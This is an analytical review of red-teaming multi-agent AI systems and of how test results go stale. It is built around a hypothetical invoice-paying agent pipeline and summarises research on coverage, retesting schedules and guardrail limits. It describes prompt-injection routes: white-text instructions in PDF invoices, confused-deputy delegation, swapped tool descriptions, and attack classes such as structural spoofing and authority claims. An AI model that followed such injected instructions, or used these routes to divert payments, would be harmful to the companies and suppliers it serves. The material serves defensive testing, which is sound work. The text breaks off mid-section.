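# Whether red-team results for a changing multi-agent system go stale, and how often to test again

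## What a red-team result claims and what can change after it

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find failures before a real attacker does. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, which used blue pieces for Prussian troops and red for the enemy. The US National Security Agency took up the idea in the 1980s to probe classified computer systems. AI companies now use the term for structured attempts to make a model, or a product built on one, misbehave.

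Some of these products are AI agents. An agent is a language model running in a loop: it plans a step, acts through software tools and observes the outcome. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, defines a multi-agent system as one with several agents that can affect what the others do or know. Two agents may be linked by a message, a call from one program to another or a shared folder, so agents that never message each other can still pass on an attack through a file.

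Testing the agents one at a time does not show whether the system is safe. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) calls security in these systems "non-compositional", meaning that individually safe agents can combine into an unsafe whole. Reid and colleagues describe a simple case, the confused deputy, in which an agent that lacks permission for an action asks an agent that has it. The permitted agent complies because developers generally do not train models to question the authority behind a request. A red team therefore has to attack the assembled system, and its results apply to the version it tested, which the owner then goes on changing. A result is stale when it no longer supports its claim because the system, its surroundings or the attackers have changed.

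### An invoice system

A hypothetical company uses three agents to pay its suppliers. The reader agent opens invoices and extracts the supplier, the amount and the account number. The planner agent matches each invoice to a purchase order and decides whether to pay. The payment agent sends the money. Outside firms run two tool servers for the company. The document server turns PDFs into text and looks up orders, and the payments server makes transfers. The agents reach both servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used specification for how AI applications find and call outside tools.

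*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) describes attacks on real software of this kind, a four-agent implementation of Google's Agent Payments Protocol with separate agents for shopping, selling, processing payments and holding credentials. The main threat there, as in the invoice system, is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an agent reads, meant to make it act against its user's wishes. In the invoice system, anyone who can send the company an invoice can attempt this.

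A red team attacks a configuration, the exact combination of parts in place at the time. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) describes a multi-agent system by each agent's role, its permitted tools and the other agents allowed to send it messages. That is a good start, but checking later whether the system has changed requires a longer list.

| Part of the configuration | Setting when the red team attacked |
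|---|---|
| Models | One dated model version behind all three agents |
| Prompts | A separate standing instruction for each agent |
| Tools | Document server: read file, look up order. Payments server: make transfer |
| Permissions | Reader and planner: document server only. Payment agent: transfers up to €10,000 |
| Memory | The planner's list of known suppliers and their accounts |
| Protocol versions | MCP 2025-11-25, plus a fixed release of each tool server |
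| Connections | Reader to planner, planner to payment agent, no other path |

### What the red team reports

Suppose the red team hides white text in a PDF invoice, and in 9 of 25 attempts the payment agent sends money to the attacker's account. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet the attacker's goal, is 36 percent. The team also tries thirty other techniques, 25 times each, and none of them moves any money.

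Those numbers mean little without the conditions under which they were measured. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a measured harm rate depends on the model, the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling method, so a tester can change the number without changing the model. For example, the experiments in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* used 50 payloads for each of 14 kinds of attack, with rewrites of payloads that failed in early rounds, and ran them on three models. The paper reports the highest of the three rates for each attack. An average would have been lower wherever the models' rates differed.

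In *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026) say that a report should include, among other things, the attacker's assumed access, the material the attacker could influence, the number of trials, the success rate, and the model version and settings. They also separate outcomes that a pass-or-fail score would merge. For instance, they use the term "conditional penetration" for an attack that works only under particular permissions or settings. Reporting those conditions gives readers a good idea of which changes would invalidate the result.

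### Findings and the absence of findings

A single verified success proves that an attack works. If a red team reports that it found no way in, that result covers only the attacks it tried, though readers tend to read it as covering everything an attacker might try.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GreyZone*, ran four automated red-teaming services against ten open-source agent applications, with 46 attack scenarios and three runs per service on each. A separate program checked the application's records to see whether a violation had happened. Between them, the services succeeded at least once in 18 scenarios. In four of those 18, only one service succeeded, and only in one run, so a customer of any other service would have received a clean report on them.

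One of the 46 scenarios is close to the invoice system. It is a multi-agent banking application with the attack planted in the fields of an invoice. None of the 12 runs succeeded. Zhou and colleagues take such results to mean only that the service did not demonstrate the attack under the tested conditions. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025, so it would be odd to conclude that they are hard to fool. The services may have been poor at this attack.

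If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of *n* clean tries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives the highest success rate that is still plausible after *n* clean tries. For 520 clean prompts, the size of one well-known test set, Kaur gets 0.57 percent, or about one in 174. For 12 clean runs, the same formula gives 22 percent, which is optimistic because the formula treats four different services as one attacker making independent tries.

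A clean result is still evidence of a lower harm rate, and Kaur calculates how strong that evidence is. If the harm rate is either 1 percent or 0.5 percent, a clean run of 520 prompts shifts the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the rate is either 0.1 percent or 0.05 percent, the same run shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3, and a single harmful output would have been stronger evidence for the higher rate than the clean run is for the lower one.

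A finding and an absence of findings also go out of date differently. When attackers improve but the system stays the same, a finding remains true, while an absence of findings loses value. When the system changes, either may no longer hold. The owner can easily recheck a finding by replaying the attack, but replaying the 30 failed techniques shows only whether those 30 still fail, and doesn't test routes that did not exist during the original test. If a replay of a successful attack fails, that is also just an absence of findings, because the weakness may still be there even if the old wording no longer triggers it.

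### Three meanings of "protocol"

When people say an agent system's protocol has changed, they may mean the published message specification, the tool definitions and permissions, or the rules on which agents may talk or delegate to which others. Each kind of change affects an old test result differently.

The message specification is the easiest to track, because its maintainers publish dated versions. The current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is 2026-07-28, which moved the protocol to a stateless core, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). But the current version may still change without a new date, because under MCP's versioning policy the date changes only when an update breaks compatibility with older software.

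The MCP version also doesn't identify the release of any particular tool, and a change in a tool can reverse the effect of an identical request. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) documents this in real releases. If an agent asks GitHub's MCP server to create a code repository and gives only a name, version 1.3.0 creates a public repository and version 1.4.0 creates a private one. The tool's description changed along with its behaviour. With the database server DBHub, the relevant description stayed the same, but release 0.22.2 altered data in its supposedly read-only mode, while release 0.22.6 rejected the same call in five out of five runs.

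Both upgrades made the tools safer, so an out-of-date red-team result can overstate the risk. A later change can also undo the improvement. In one of Kim and Kang's test deployments, a routine rollback to the older GitHub release turned requests for private repositories into requests for public ones. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes a more serious case, in which a hostile operator's server passes a security review with harmless tool descriptions and then silently replaces them. According to the catalogue, MCP clients did not alert users to such a swap as of March 2026.

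Delegation rules determine how agents are connected, and an owner can change them without touching a model or a tool. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) tests how much these connections matter, using groups of six agents in which one is an attacker trying to sway the rest. After ten rounds of messages, the attack success rate averaged 0.65 with the attacker at the hub of a star-shaped network, 0.33 when every agent could talk to every other, and 0.24 with the attacker at the end of one arm of the star. The ranking held across six families of models. A red team that had tested only with the attacker at the end of an arm would have reported roughly a third of the success rate at the hub.

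### Three ways for a result to go stale

Changes to the system itself are an obvious way for a red-team result to go stale. A careful owner will log most of them, but an empty change log does not prove that nothing changed. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) analyses a deployment in which an agent's performance also changed outside the recorded production releases. The study measured quality of work, not resistance to attack, but its lesson about release histories applies to both.

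The system's surroundings, including data, outside tools and other people's agents, can also change while the system itself stays the same. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes its evaluation in a marketplace with a handful of other agents. Six months later, dozens of agents from many providers compete for the same scarce slots, and the conditions of the old evaluation no longer exist. For the invoice company, the equivalent might be a large supplier whose own agent starts writing its invoices and answering queries about them.

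Finally, attackers improve. *AutoDojo* (2026) includes a test in which a user asks an agent to pay a bill that contains text meant to redirect the money. The PIGuard filter scores each sentence, removes the suspicious block and cuts the success of the standard attack to zero. The adaptive attack in the same study has the same goal but uses different wording. A test that used only the standard wording would have given the filter a perfect score, which would have held only while attackers kept to that wording.

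### Why passing the old tests is not enough

Owners retest in two ways. They rerun a regression suite, which is a stored set of known attacks, to check that old repairs still work. They also do discovery testing, which is an open-ended search for unknown attacks. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) argues for both, because fixed suites make results comparable but a red team should also find new failures.

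At the invoice company, the owner has repaired the white-text attack. A new check blocks any transfer request whose account number doesn't match the planner's list of known suppliers. The white-text invoice goes into the regression suite. Three ordinary changes occur over the next few months. Two resemble changes that *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for regression testing of agents, makes on purpose when it swaps the underlying model and alters tool descriptions.

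The company first moves the agents to a new model. The stored invoice still fails to extract any money, but the red team tuned its wording to the old model, and the new model may ignore that wording but follow a different version. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* found that vulnerability varied a good deal between models.

Then the payments firm rewrites the description of its transfer tool. The account number is now optional, and if a request leaves it out, the server uses the account printed on the attached invoice. This is the same kind of change as GitHub's new default. If an injected instruction told the agent to leave the field blank, the repair would have no account number to compare. The suite still passes because the stored attack always supplies an account number, which the repair catches.

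Last, the company lets the reader send invoices marked "urgent" straight to the payment agent. A dishonest supplier on the approved list can now bill for goods nobody ordered and avoid the planner's comparison with the purchase order by marking the invoice urgent. This makes the payment agent a confused deputy. The suite passes again because none of the stored invoices contains the word "urgent".

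In all three cases, the repair has kept its retention, meaning it still blocks the attack it was shown to block. But coverage, the share of possible attacks that testing has reached, has fallen because the changes opened routes that no test has tried. A pass can mean even less when only the attackers have changed, because the suite is rerunning old attacks against an unchanged system. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) describes a similar problem in intrusion detection, where datasets from the early 1990s went out of date within two years but stayed in wide use for more than a decade.

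The regression suite is still useful. If the payments firm rolled back to a release with an old flaw, replaying the stored attack would expose it in minutes, while an open-ended search might use its whole budget elsewhere and miss it. But a pass supports only the claim that the white-text attack is still fixed. The company would need a new search to repeat the red team's other claim, that it found no way in.

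## Mathematical models of testing, repair and a growing attack surface

After its three changes, the invoice company has to search for attacks again. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) works out how long such a search should be for an idealised system. In the model, testers attack the system in rounds, and the owner repairs whatever they find before the next round starts. A round can last an hour or three months, so the paper gives its results in rounds rather than days.

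### Finding, repairing and retaining

At the start of round *t*, the active attack surface Xₜ is the set of attacks that the system makes possible. The covered set Dₜ holds the attacks that the current defence stops. The rest form the unresolved set, Vₜ = Xₜ minus Dₜ. An attack can include its circumstances, such as the earlier conversation and the available tools, so the same white-text invoice may count as a new attack once the payment agent has a new tool. If the system's responses to the same input vary, an attack can count as covered when its chance of success is below a threshold chosen in advance.

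Majumdar and Chavan make three assumptions:

- Discovery: in every round, the testers find each unresolved attack with probability at least ε, whatever happened in earlier rounds. In symbols, P(x ∈ Zₜ | history) ≥ ε for every x in Vₜ, where Zₜ is the set of attacks found in round *t*.
- Repair: the owner fixes every attack that the testers find before the next round, so Zₜ ∩ Vₜ ⊆ Dₜ₊₁.
- Retention: no later change undoes a repair, so Dₜ ⊆ Dₜ₊₁.

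Suppose for now that the surface never changes and contains N attacks. In each round that a given attack is still open, the testers find it with probability at least ε and the owner then repairs it, so it survives the round with probability at most 1 − ε. Retention means that a repaired attack never comes back, so the chance that the attack is still open after *t* rounds is at most (1 − ε)ᵗ. The rounds don't have to be independent, because the discovery assumption holds whatever happened in earlier rounds.

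The chance that at least one of the N attacks is still open can't exceed the sum of their individual chances. This gives the main result:

P(some attack is open after *t* rounds) ≤ N(1 − ε)ᵗ

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so the owner eventually covers the whole surface with probability 1. Majumdar and Chavan also give the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

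### What a change costs

Say the surface has 1,000 attacks, ε is 0.05, and the owner accepts a 5 percent chance (δ) of having missed something. Majumdar and Chavan simplify the bound to *t* ≥ ln(N/δ)/ε. Here ln(1,000/0.05) is 9.90, and dividing by 0.05 gives 198.07, so the owner needs at most 199 rounds. (The unsimplified bound gives 194.)

Suppose the owner has covered all 1,000 attacks, and a change then reopens 50 of them and adds 100 new ones. Only unresolved attacks count, so N is now 150. The same formula gives ln(150/0.05)/0.05, or 161 rounds. The new search has 15 percent as many attacks to cover as the first, but it takes 81 percent as long.

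This is because N appears inside a logarithm. Each round removes at least 5 percent of the remaining attacks on average, so the first campaign could get from 1,000 attacks down to 150 in about 37 rounds. It spent the other 160 or so rounds making sure the last 150 were removed. The change puts the owner back at the point where 150 attacks remain.

| Unresolved attacks | Rounds needed for 95 percent confidence |
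|---|---|
| 1 | 60 |
| 10 | 106 |
| 100 | 153 |
| 150 | 161 |
| 1,000 | 199 |

Even one new attack requires 60 rounds of testing, because the testers have to continue until they would probably have found it. These figures are worst-case guarantees, and a typical campaign would finish sooner. The comparison looks similar for averages, with the tighter of the paper's two bounds giving about 155 rounds for the first campaign and 118 for the second.

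A regression suite barely shortens the search. If the owner kept all 50 of the reopened attacks on file, a replay would expose them immediately, but the search for the 100 unknown attacks would still take 153 rounds, eight fewer than without the replay. The replay is still worth doing because it closes a third of the holes at once.

The values N = 1,000 and ε = 0.05 are only illustrations. A wrong guess for N matters little, since the first campaign needs only 46 more rounds if the true number is ten times higher. The choice of ε matters far more, because halving it doubles the number of rounds, and it has to hold even for the attack that is hardest to find. In the GreyZone tests of automated red-teaming services, four attacks succeeded in only one of 12 runs, and there may be others that no service would find in a hundred runs. A single attack with a 1-in-1,000 chance of discovery per round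 would need about 3,000 rounds by itself.

Owners can do much better if each repair stops a whole family of attacks. The invoice company's check on account numbers blocks any request that names an unknown account, however the attacker words the invoice. Majumdar and Chavan give an example in which each round samples one of N attacks at random. When *k* attacks remain unrepaired, finding one of them takes N/*k* rounds on average. Adding up these waits gives about 7,485 rounds for 1,000 attacks repaired one at a time, but only about 519 if the attacks fall into 100 families of ten and each repair closes a family.

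Repairs can also fail. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a find-and-repair loop in commercial use at the security company Sangfor. A small guardrail model screens the inputs and outputs of a larger one, and a team of agents retrains the guardrail when staff confirm that it has missed something. Each new threat took 16 to 24 hours, and over two months the loop closed 14 of 15 without a human taking over. Majumdar and Chavan handle imperfect repair by multiplying ε by the chance that a repair works, provided that failed repairs don't damage earlier ones. With a chance of 14 in 15, the 199 rounds become 213, so an occasional failed repair adds few rounds compared with a low chance of discovery.

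### A surface that keeps growing

Most agent systems gain tools and connections over time. Majumdar and Chavan extend their result to an attack surface that grows without limit, using longer conversations as their main example. Each attack *x* now has its own discovery probability εₓ, and the chance that it is still open *s* rounds after it first becomes possible is at most (1 − εₓ)ˢ. With probability 1, the owner eventually covers each attack and keeps it covered.

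Even with this guarantee, the owner may never have all the attacks covered at once, and an attacker needs only one that is still open. Suppose that in every round ten new attacks become possible and the testers have a 5 percent chance of finding each open attack. An attack then stays open for 20 rounds on average, so there are about 200 open attacks at any time, for as long as the system keeps growing. Doubling the chance of discovery would cut that number to about 100.

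The model also lets the owner repair any number of attacks between rounds, which a small team can't do. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) instead treats repair as a queue. New vulnerabilities appear at rate γ, the defender discovers each one at rate δ_d, and the repair team works through the discovered ones in order at rate μ. If γ is at least as large as μ, the queue grows without limit. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) also describes how vulnerabilities build up when they arrive faster than defenders can patch them.

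When repair keeps up, a vulnerability stays open for 1/δ_d + 1/(μ − γ) on average. In one of Cosandal and colleagues' examples, γ is 0.8, μ is 1 and δ_d is 0.25, so a vulnerability remains undiscovered for an average of four time units and then in the repair queue for five. Doubling the repair rate would cut the average time in the queue to about 0.8 units but would not change the time to discovery. After that, the owner should spend on finding attacks, because more repair staff would achieve little.

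Cosandal and colleagues also let each active attacker attract others. In that version, the expected number of exploits per vulnerability is finite only if the attackers' net growth rate is below both δ_d and μ − γ. In the example above, the growth rate is 0.15 and the expected number is 34. If AI then doubles the attackers' recruitment rate and the defender's discovery and repair rates, the growth rate rises to 0.55 but the discovery rate only to 0.50, so the expected number becomes infinite. The average is infinite because of a few very long-lived vulnerabilities, not because every vulnerability attracts endless attacks. The result also depends on attackers never losing interest, and the average stays finite in the paper's other model, where interest fades. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a retesting schedule stays adequate when both sides get the same tools.

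### Which assumption a protocol change breaks

Changes to tool definitions, delegation rules and the message specification can each break a different assumption of the coverage theorem.

| What changes | Example in the invoice system | Assumption broken | Effect on the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool definitions | The payments server returns to a release with an old flaw | Retention | Old attacks become unresolved again |
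| Delegation rules | Urgent invoices skip the planner | Fixed surface | New attacks join the unresolved set |
| Message specification | The testers' software can't use the new version | Discovery | No bound until the testers can reach the new attacks |

A real change may break more than one of these. For instance, making the account number optional weakened an old repair and opened a new route.

Retention can also fail when the owner updates a model. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) uses the term "model safety regression" for updates that weaken a protection an agent later relies on. For example, training a model further for one task may change what it refuses to do in others. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) found that attacks succeeded in 2.72 percent of attempts on Anthropic's Fable 5 and 8.19 percent on its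 successor, Fable 5.1, although the attacking model also changed between the two tests.

Majumdar and Chavan therefore suggest testing retention at every update. The owner keeps a growing list of known attacks and a list of harmless inputs, and accepts an update only if it blocks everything on the first list and allows everything on the second. Without the harmless inputs, a filter that blocked everything would pass the test. To extend the claim from the listed attacks to a whole family, the owner would need to define the family and give an argument that covers all of it.

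New connections break the assumption that the attack surface is fixed. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a minimal example in which one agent has capability A, another has capability B, and a forbidden outcome requires both. Each agent is safe alone, but together they can produce the forbidden outcome. In the invoice system, the two capabilities are reading text from outsiders and sending money, and the route for urgent invoices connected them directly.

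Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old and that security specialists have studied such combinations for decades. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) includes a similar theorem that a reviewer who examines agent skills one at a time can't observe dangers that exist only in combination. Spera examined 900 records of multi-tool tasks from public benchmarks and found that 42.6 percent involved a step with several prerequisites. Those steps weren't necessarily dangerous, but they show that combinations matter in ordinary work. They also suggest that the attack surface can grow faster than the number of parts, since adding a tenth tool creates nine new pairs.

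The theorem's worst case is an attack that testers have no way to try. Its ε is zero, so the bound on its chance of staying open is 100 percent however many rounds they run. The chance of discovery can also fade as testers move on to other things. Majumdar and Chavan prove that if the sum of these fading chances over all future rounds is infinite, the probability that the attack stays open still goes to zero. For example, if the chance in round *t* is 1/*t*, starting from round 2, the attack is still open after round *n* with probability 1/*n*. If the chance is 1/*t*², the sum is finite, and the attack has a 50 percent chance of staying open forever. A good testing tool may therefore not be enough if its owner uses it ever more rarely. Experiments are needed to find out whether such tools keep reaching new techniques even in regular use.

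### Vassilev's incompleteness argument

The coverage theorem seems to conflict with a better-known result. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) argues that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The argument adapts Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which showed that a finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable.

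The proof starts from a policy that forbids certain prompts. The policy forbids infinitely many, because a forbidden prompt is still forbidden when someone lengthens it with a harmless preface. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, so the statement "every program that outputs prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits" is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

Suppose a checker could verify the statement for some *x* and a very large *n*. Then a program could search through all prompts and all possible proofs, and print the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof. Storing *n* takes about log₂ *n* bits, and the rest of the program has a fixed length, so for large *n* the whole program is shorter than *n* bits. Yet it outputs that prompt, *x*, which contradicts the statement the checker verified. So there are true statements of this kind that the checker can never verify.

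Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the proof. The unverifiable statement in the proof is about the length of programs that output the prompt, and a filter can recognise an attack without determining that length. A filter that blocks every prompt lets no attack through, and it doesn't use program length at all.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) restates the argument as a claim that a fixed verifier can't certify every case of acceptable behaviour once the cases are complex enough. Failing to certify a safe case is different from letting an attack through. Even this claim may be too strong, because the statement Hasan proves uncertifiable is "this case complies and is complex". For a simple policy, such as a ban on certain words, a verifier can easily confirm that a case complies.

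*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) states more precisely when a perfect guard can exist. For a model that can output any string, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if an algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. An algorithm can check outputs against a list of banned phrases, but none can decide for every program whether it would do something harmful when run. Any guard that blocks all such harmful programs therefore also blocks infinitely many harmless ones. If outputs have a maximum length, a perfect guard exists in principle, though it may be impractical. The theorem also sets no minimum error rate for ordinary use.

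Amer and colleagues point out that it is often possible to control actions exactly. A monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on particular actions if it sees every action and can stop each one. The invoice company could enforce "no transfers to unlisted accounts" this way. That condition no longer held once the account number was optional, because the payments server filled in an account that the company's check never saw.

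*IEEE Security & Privacy* published Vassilev's article in May 2026. In June, NIST presented the proof as support for replacing a "one and done" security model with continuous monitoring and updating. There, Vassilev recommends constant red teaming, continuous updates to guardrails, and preparation for quick recovery after a successful attack. The aim is to make new exploits cost more than attackers can afford.

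This is sensible advice, but the proof offers little help in carrying it out. At most, it shows that no set of guardrails can be both complete and permanent. It doesn't account for how fast the system changes, how many attacks remain open or the chance of finding one, and it applies equally to a system that changes daily and one that never changes. It therefore can't be used to decide whether the invoice company should retest every week or every year, and neither Vassilev nor NIST names an interval.

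Majumdar and Chavan reply that Vassilev's result concerns fixed defences, while owners update theirs. Every version of a defence can have a hole without any one hole lasting through all the versions. For example, if an owner faces an endless list of attacks and has covered the first *t* of them by round *t*, the defence is incomplete in every round, as Vassilev's theorem requires, but each attack on the list eventually stops working for good.

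On a finite surface, updates that retain earlier repairs can eventually close every hole. Majumdar and Chavan note that this is consistent with the incompleteness result if the finite surface is only part of a larger universe of attacks, or if the updates aren't limited to the kind of defence that the incompleteness result covers. In practice, both results imply that owners should keep searching and updating. Majumdar and Chavan's result is more useful for planning because an owner can put numbers into it, but a protocol change may break its assumptions.

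### A game between defender and attacker

The coverage theorem leaves out costs and treats attackers as fixed. In the second half of their paper, Majumdar and Chavan use a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits first and the attacker responds. The defender chooses how much to spend on finding vulnerabilities and on repairing them after a compromise. The attacker sees this and decides how hard to search.

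The defender and attacker then race to find a vulnerability. The defender finds it at rate *m* and the attacker at rate *ra*, where *a* is the attacker's effort and *r* is how productive that effort is. The attacker wins with probability *ra*/(*ra* + *m*). After a win, the exploit remains usable for 1/μ on average, where μ is now the rate of repair after a compromise. The attacker earns *v* per unit of that time and pays *c* per unit of effort.

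Majumdar and Chavan solve for the attacker's best level of effort. If the product *m*μ is at least θ = *vr*/*c*, attacking isn't worth the cost and the attacker does nothing. This is a precise version of the goal that NIST describes. If the product is below θ, the probability of compromise is

*p* = 1 − √(*m*μ/θ)

and the expected compromise time is *p*/μ.

In this formula, faster repair makes a compromise less likely if discovery stays the same. It also leads the attacker to search less, because an exploit that lasts a shorter time is worth less. In one of the paper's examples, the defender leaves *m* at 1 and raises μ from 1 to about 1.65, which lowers the probability of compromise from 0.50 to 0.36 and the expected compromise time from 0.50 to 0.22.

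The result is different when the defender pays for both discovery and repair, attacks continue, and repair becomes cheaper. The defender then buys more repair and less discovery. Faster repair discourages the attacker, but slower discovery makes the race easier for the attacker to win. In this model the two effects cancel exactly, because the benefit of extra discovery depends on *m* and μ only through their product. The defender buys discovery until that benefit equals its price, so the product stays the same if the price of discovery does.

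Majumdar and Chavan compare two defenders who face the same attacker, with θ at 16. The first can't speed up repair, so μ stays at 1 and *m* rises to 2.78. The second can invest in both and chooses *m* = 1.21 and μ = 2.30. The product of *m* and μ is 2.78 in both cases, so each defender suffers a compromise with probability 0.58. But the expected compromise time is 0.58 for the first and 0.25 for the second, an improvement that counting compromises alone would miss.

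Majumdar and Chavan say their parameters are illustrative. In their model, the defender's loss grows the longer an exploit remains usable. This assumption fits an attacker who quietly reads company files for weeks better than it fits the invoice system, where the first fraudulent transfer may be irreversible and quick repair would only prevent further ones. An owner facing that kind of loss should spend more on finding attacks in advance than is optimal in the model.

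## Experiments on how much of the attack space a red team reaches

A retest may succeed with a technique that the first red team never tried. The old report then looks stale, although the weakness may have been there all along. An estimate of how fast a report loses coverage should therefore start with how much it covered originally. Experiments from 2026 suggest that this initial coverage is often lower than a reader would assume from the attack success rate.

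### Success rate and coverage

To measure coverage, a tester needs a list of attack techniques. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) provides one, PIAtlas, which sorts prompt injections by how the attacker constructs the text, regardless of the attacker's goal or how the text reaches the model. PIAtlas has six classes, divided into 34 techniques and 131 narrower sub-techniques. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) defines coverage as the share of classes, techniques or sub-techniques with at least one successful attack against a given target.

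One tester can cover more of the attack space than another and still have a lower attack success rate. In the invented example below, two testers attack the same system on the same 100 tasks, and each attack uses a single attack class.

| Class | What the attacker changes | Tasks broken by tester A | Tasks broken by tester B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself, such as by cancelling earlier ones | 0 | 9 |
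| Structural spoofing | The apparent source, such as by imitating a system message | 78 | 14 |
| Obfuscation | The legibility of the text, such as by encoding it | 0 | 4 |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply, such as a claim of authority | 2 | 8 |
| Scenario framing | The situation, such as by setting up a fiction | 0 | 5 |
| Output coercion | The form of the response, such as by forbidding a refusal | 0 | 0 |
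| Attack success rate | | 80 percent | 40 percent |
| Class coverage | | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

Tester A has twice tester B's success rate. But suppose the owner fixes everything A found, so structural spoofing and social engineering no longer work. Tester A now finds nothing, while tester B still breaks 18 tasks with the other classes of attack. If the owner then upgraded the model and switched from A to B at the same time, the upgrade would appear to have caused those 18 failures.

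AutoPI's measure counts only successes, so coverage is zero both when the target resists everything and when the tester barely tried. A clean report therefore needs a list of the techniques the team attempted. The PIAtlas paper comes closer to this by proposing to judge a red team by the construction classes it has exercised, not by the number of prompts it has sent. Damianakis and Psounis offer this as a design idea and haven't run the controlled comparison that would show whether a search guided by classes finds more.

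Common tests of agent defences are narrow. AgentDojo, InjecAgent, ASB and AgentDyn, benchmarks that researchers often use to evaluate these defences, each exercise only two to four of the six attack classes, and none includes scenario framing. Obfuscation appears in only 5 percent of attacks in the curated benchmarks, but in 69 percent of a sample of 4,000 attack templates from LLMail-Inject, a public competition in which people attacked a live defence to hijack a simulated email assistant. The 69 percent reflects what attackers try rather than what works, since only about 2 percent of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and a similar competition succeeded. Still, a defence that has passed only the benchmarks has had little testing against obfuscation.

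### What a broad search finds

AutoPI is a red-teaming tool that works through the whole catalogue. For each task, a language model writes one injection for each of the 132 sub-techniques, including one added to the list. If an injection fails, the tool writes up to three variants based on a model's diagnosis of the failure. The search stops at the first success or after 529 attempts.

Damianakis and Psounis compared this full sweep with other tools on AgentDojo, where agents handle simulated email, banking, travel and chat tasks. They tested an agent running on Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, on 949 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. One of the other tools, PIMiner, uses a library of attack strategies learned beforehand. Another, Climbing the Hill, trains an attacking model by trial and error against increasingly resistant targets. AutoPI can also skip the sweep and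 use all its attempts to refine one strong attack.

| Attack tool | Tasks broken | Techniques with a success, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1 percent | 21 |
| AutoPI, refining one attack | 68.2 percent | 20 |
| PIMiner | 57.3 percent | 22 |
| AutoPI, full sweep | 42.9 percent | 31 |

Each tool had at most the full sweep's computing budget for the success rates, but the rival tools had more for the technique counts. The tool that broke the most tasks missed 13 techniques, and more than 99 percent of its successes relied at least partly on a claim of authority.

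The full sweep missed three techniques, and each worked for one of the rival tools. All 34 techniques therefore worked against this model with at least one tool, but no single tool succeeded with all of them. One tool's failure with a technique is weak evidence that the target resists it.

The searches also differed in whether they kept finding new techniques. When AutoPI refined one attack, it found 20 techniques in the first 100 attempts and no new ones in attempts 101 to 529. The full sweep found 24 in its first 100 attempts and eventually reached 31. The narrow search's chance per round of discovering the 14 techniques it never reached (ε in the coverage theorem) appears to be close to zero, so running it more often would not help much.

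AutoPI's lead may be smaller than it appears. A tool with more successes has more chances to show a new technique, so Damianakis and Psounis also compared equal samples of 98 successes. In these samples, AutoPI's full sweep averaged 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the Hill 16.5. AutoPI also builds its attacks from the same catalogue used to score them. On a measure of textual variety that doesn't use the catalogue, the full sweep led on the tasks that a standard attack couldn't break, but PIMiner equalled or beat it over all tasks. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, a much more resistant model, no tool broke more than 6 of 97 tasks, which is too few to rank the tools.

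Damianakis and Psounis cite two results from elsewhere that support this. In a Google DeepMind report, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60 percent of scenarios, but in only 36 percent when the attacker had to use one particular form of structural spoofing. The general attacker could have used that form too, but evidently didn't explore it thoroughly. In ASPIRE, another red-teaming system, a search that only refined known attacks succeeded more often than one that only explored (45.5 against 40.0 percent) but found fewer distinct vulnerabilities (24 against 81).

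Coverage can also fall while the system stays the same, because researchers keep adding techniques to the catalogue. If PIAtlas grew to 40 techniques, AutoPI's 31 of 34 would become 31 of 40. To interpret an old result after the catalogue grows, readers need the names of the techniques and the catalogue version as well as the percentage.

### A larger haul of attacks that taught less

Developers often train a model on a red team's attacks so that it learns to resist them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a red-teaming tool that breaks more tasks also provides better training material. It used two tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which both train a language model to write injections by rewarding it whenever an injection works.

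Each tool attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 560 tasks from AgentDyn. PISmith did far better by the usual standard. It broke 68.75 percent of the tasks at least once and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39 percent and collected 4,282.

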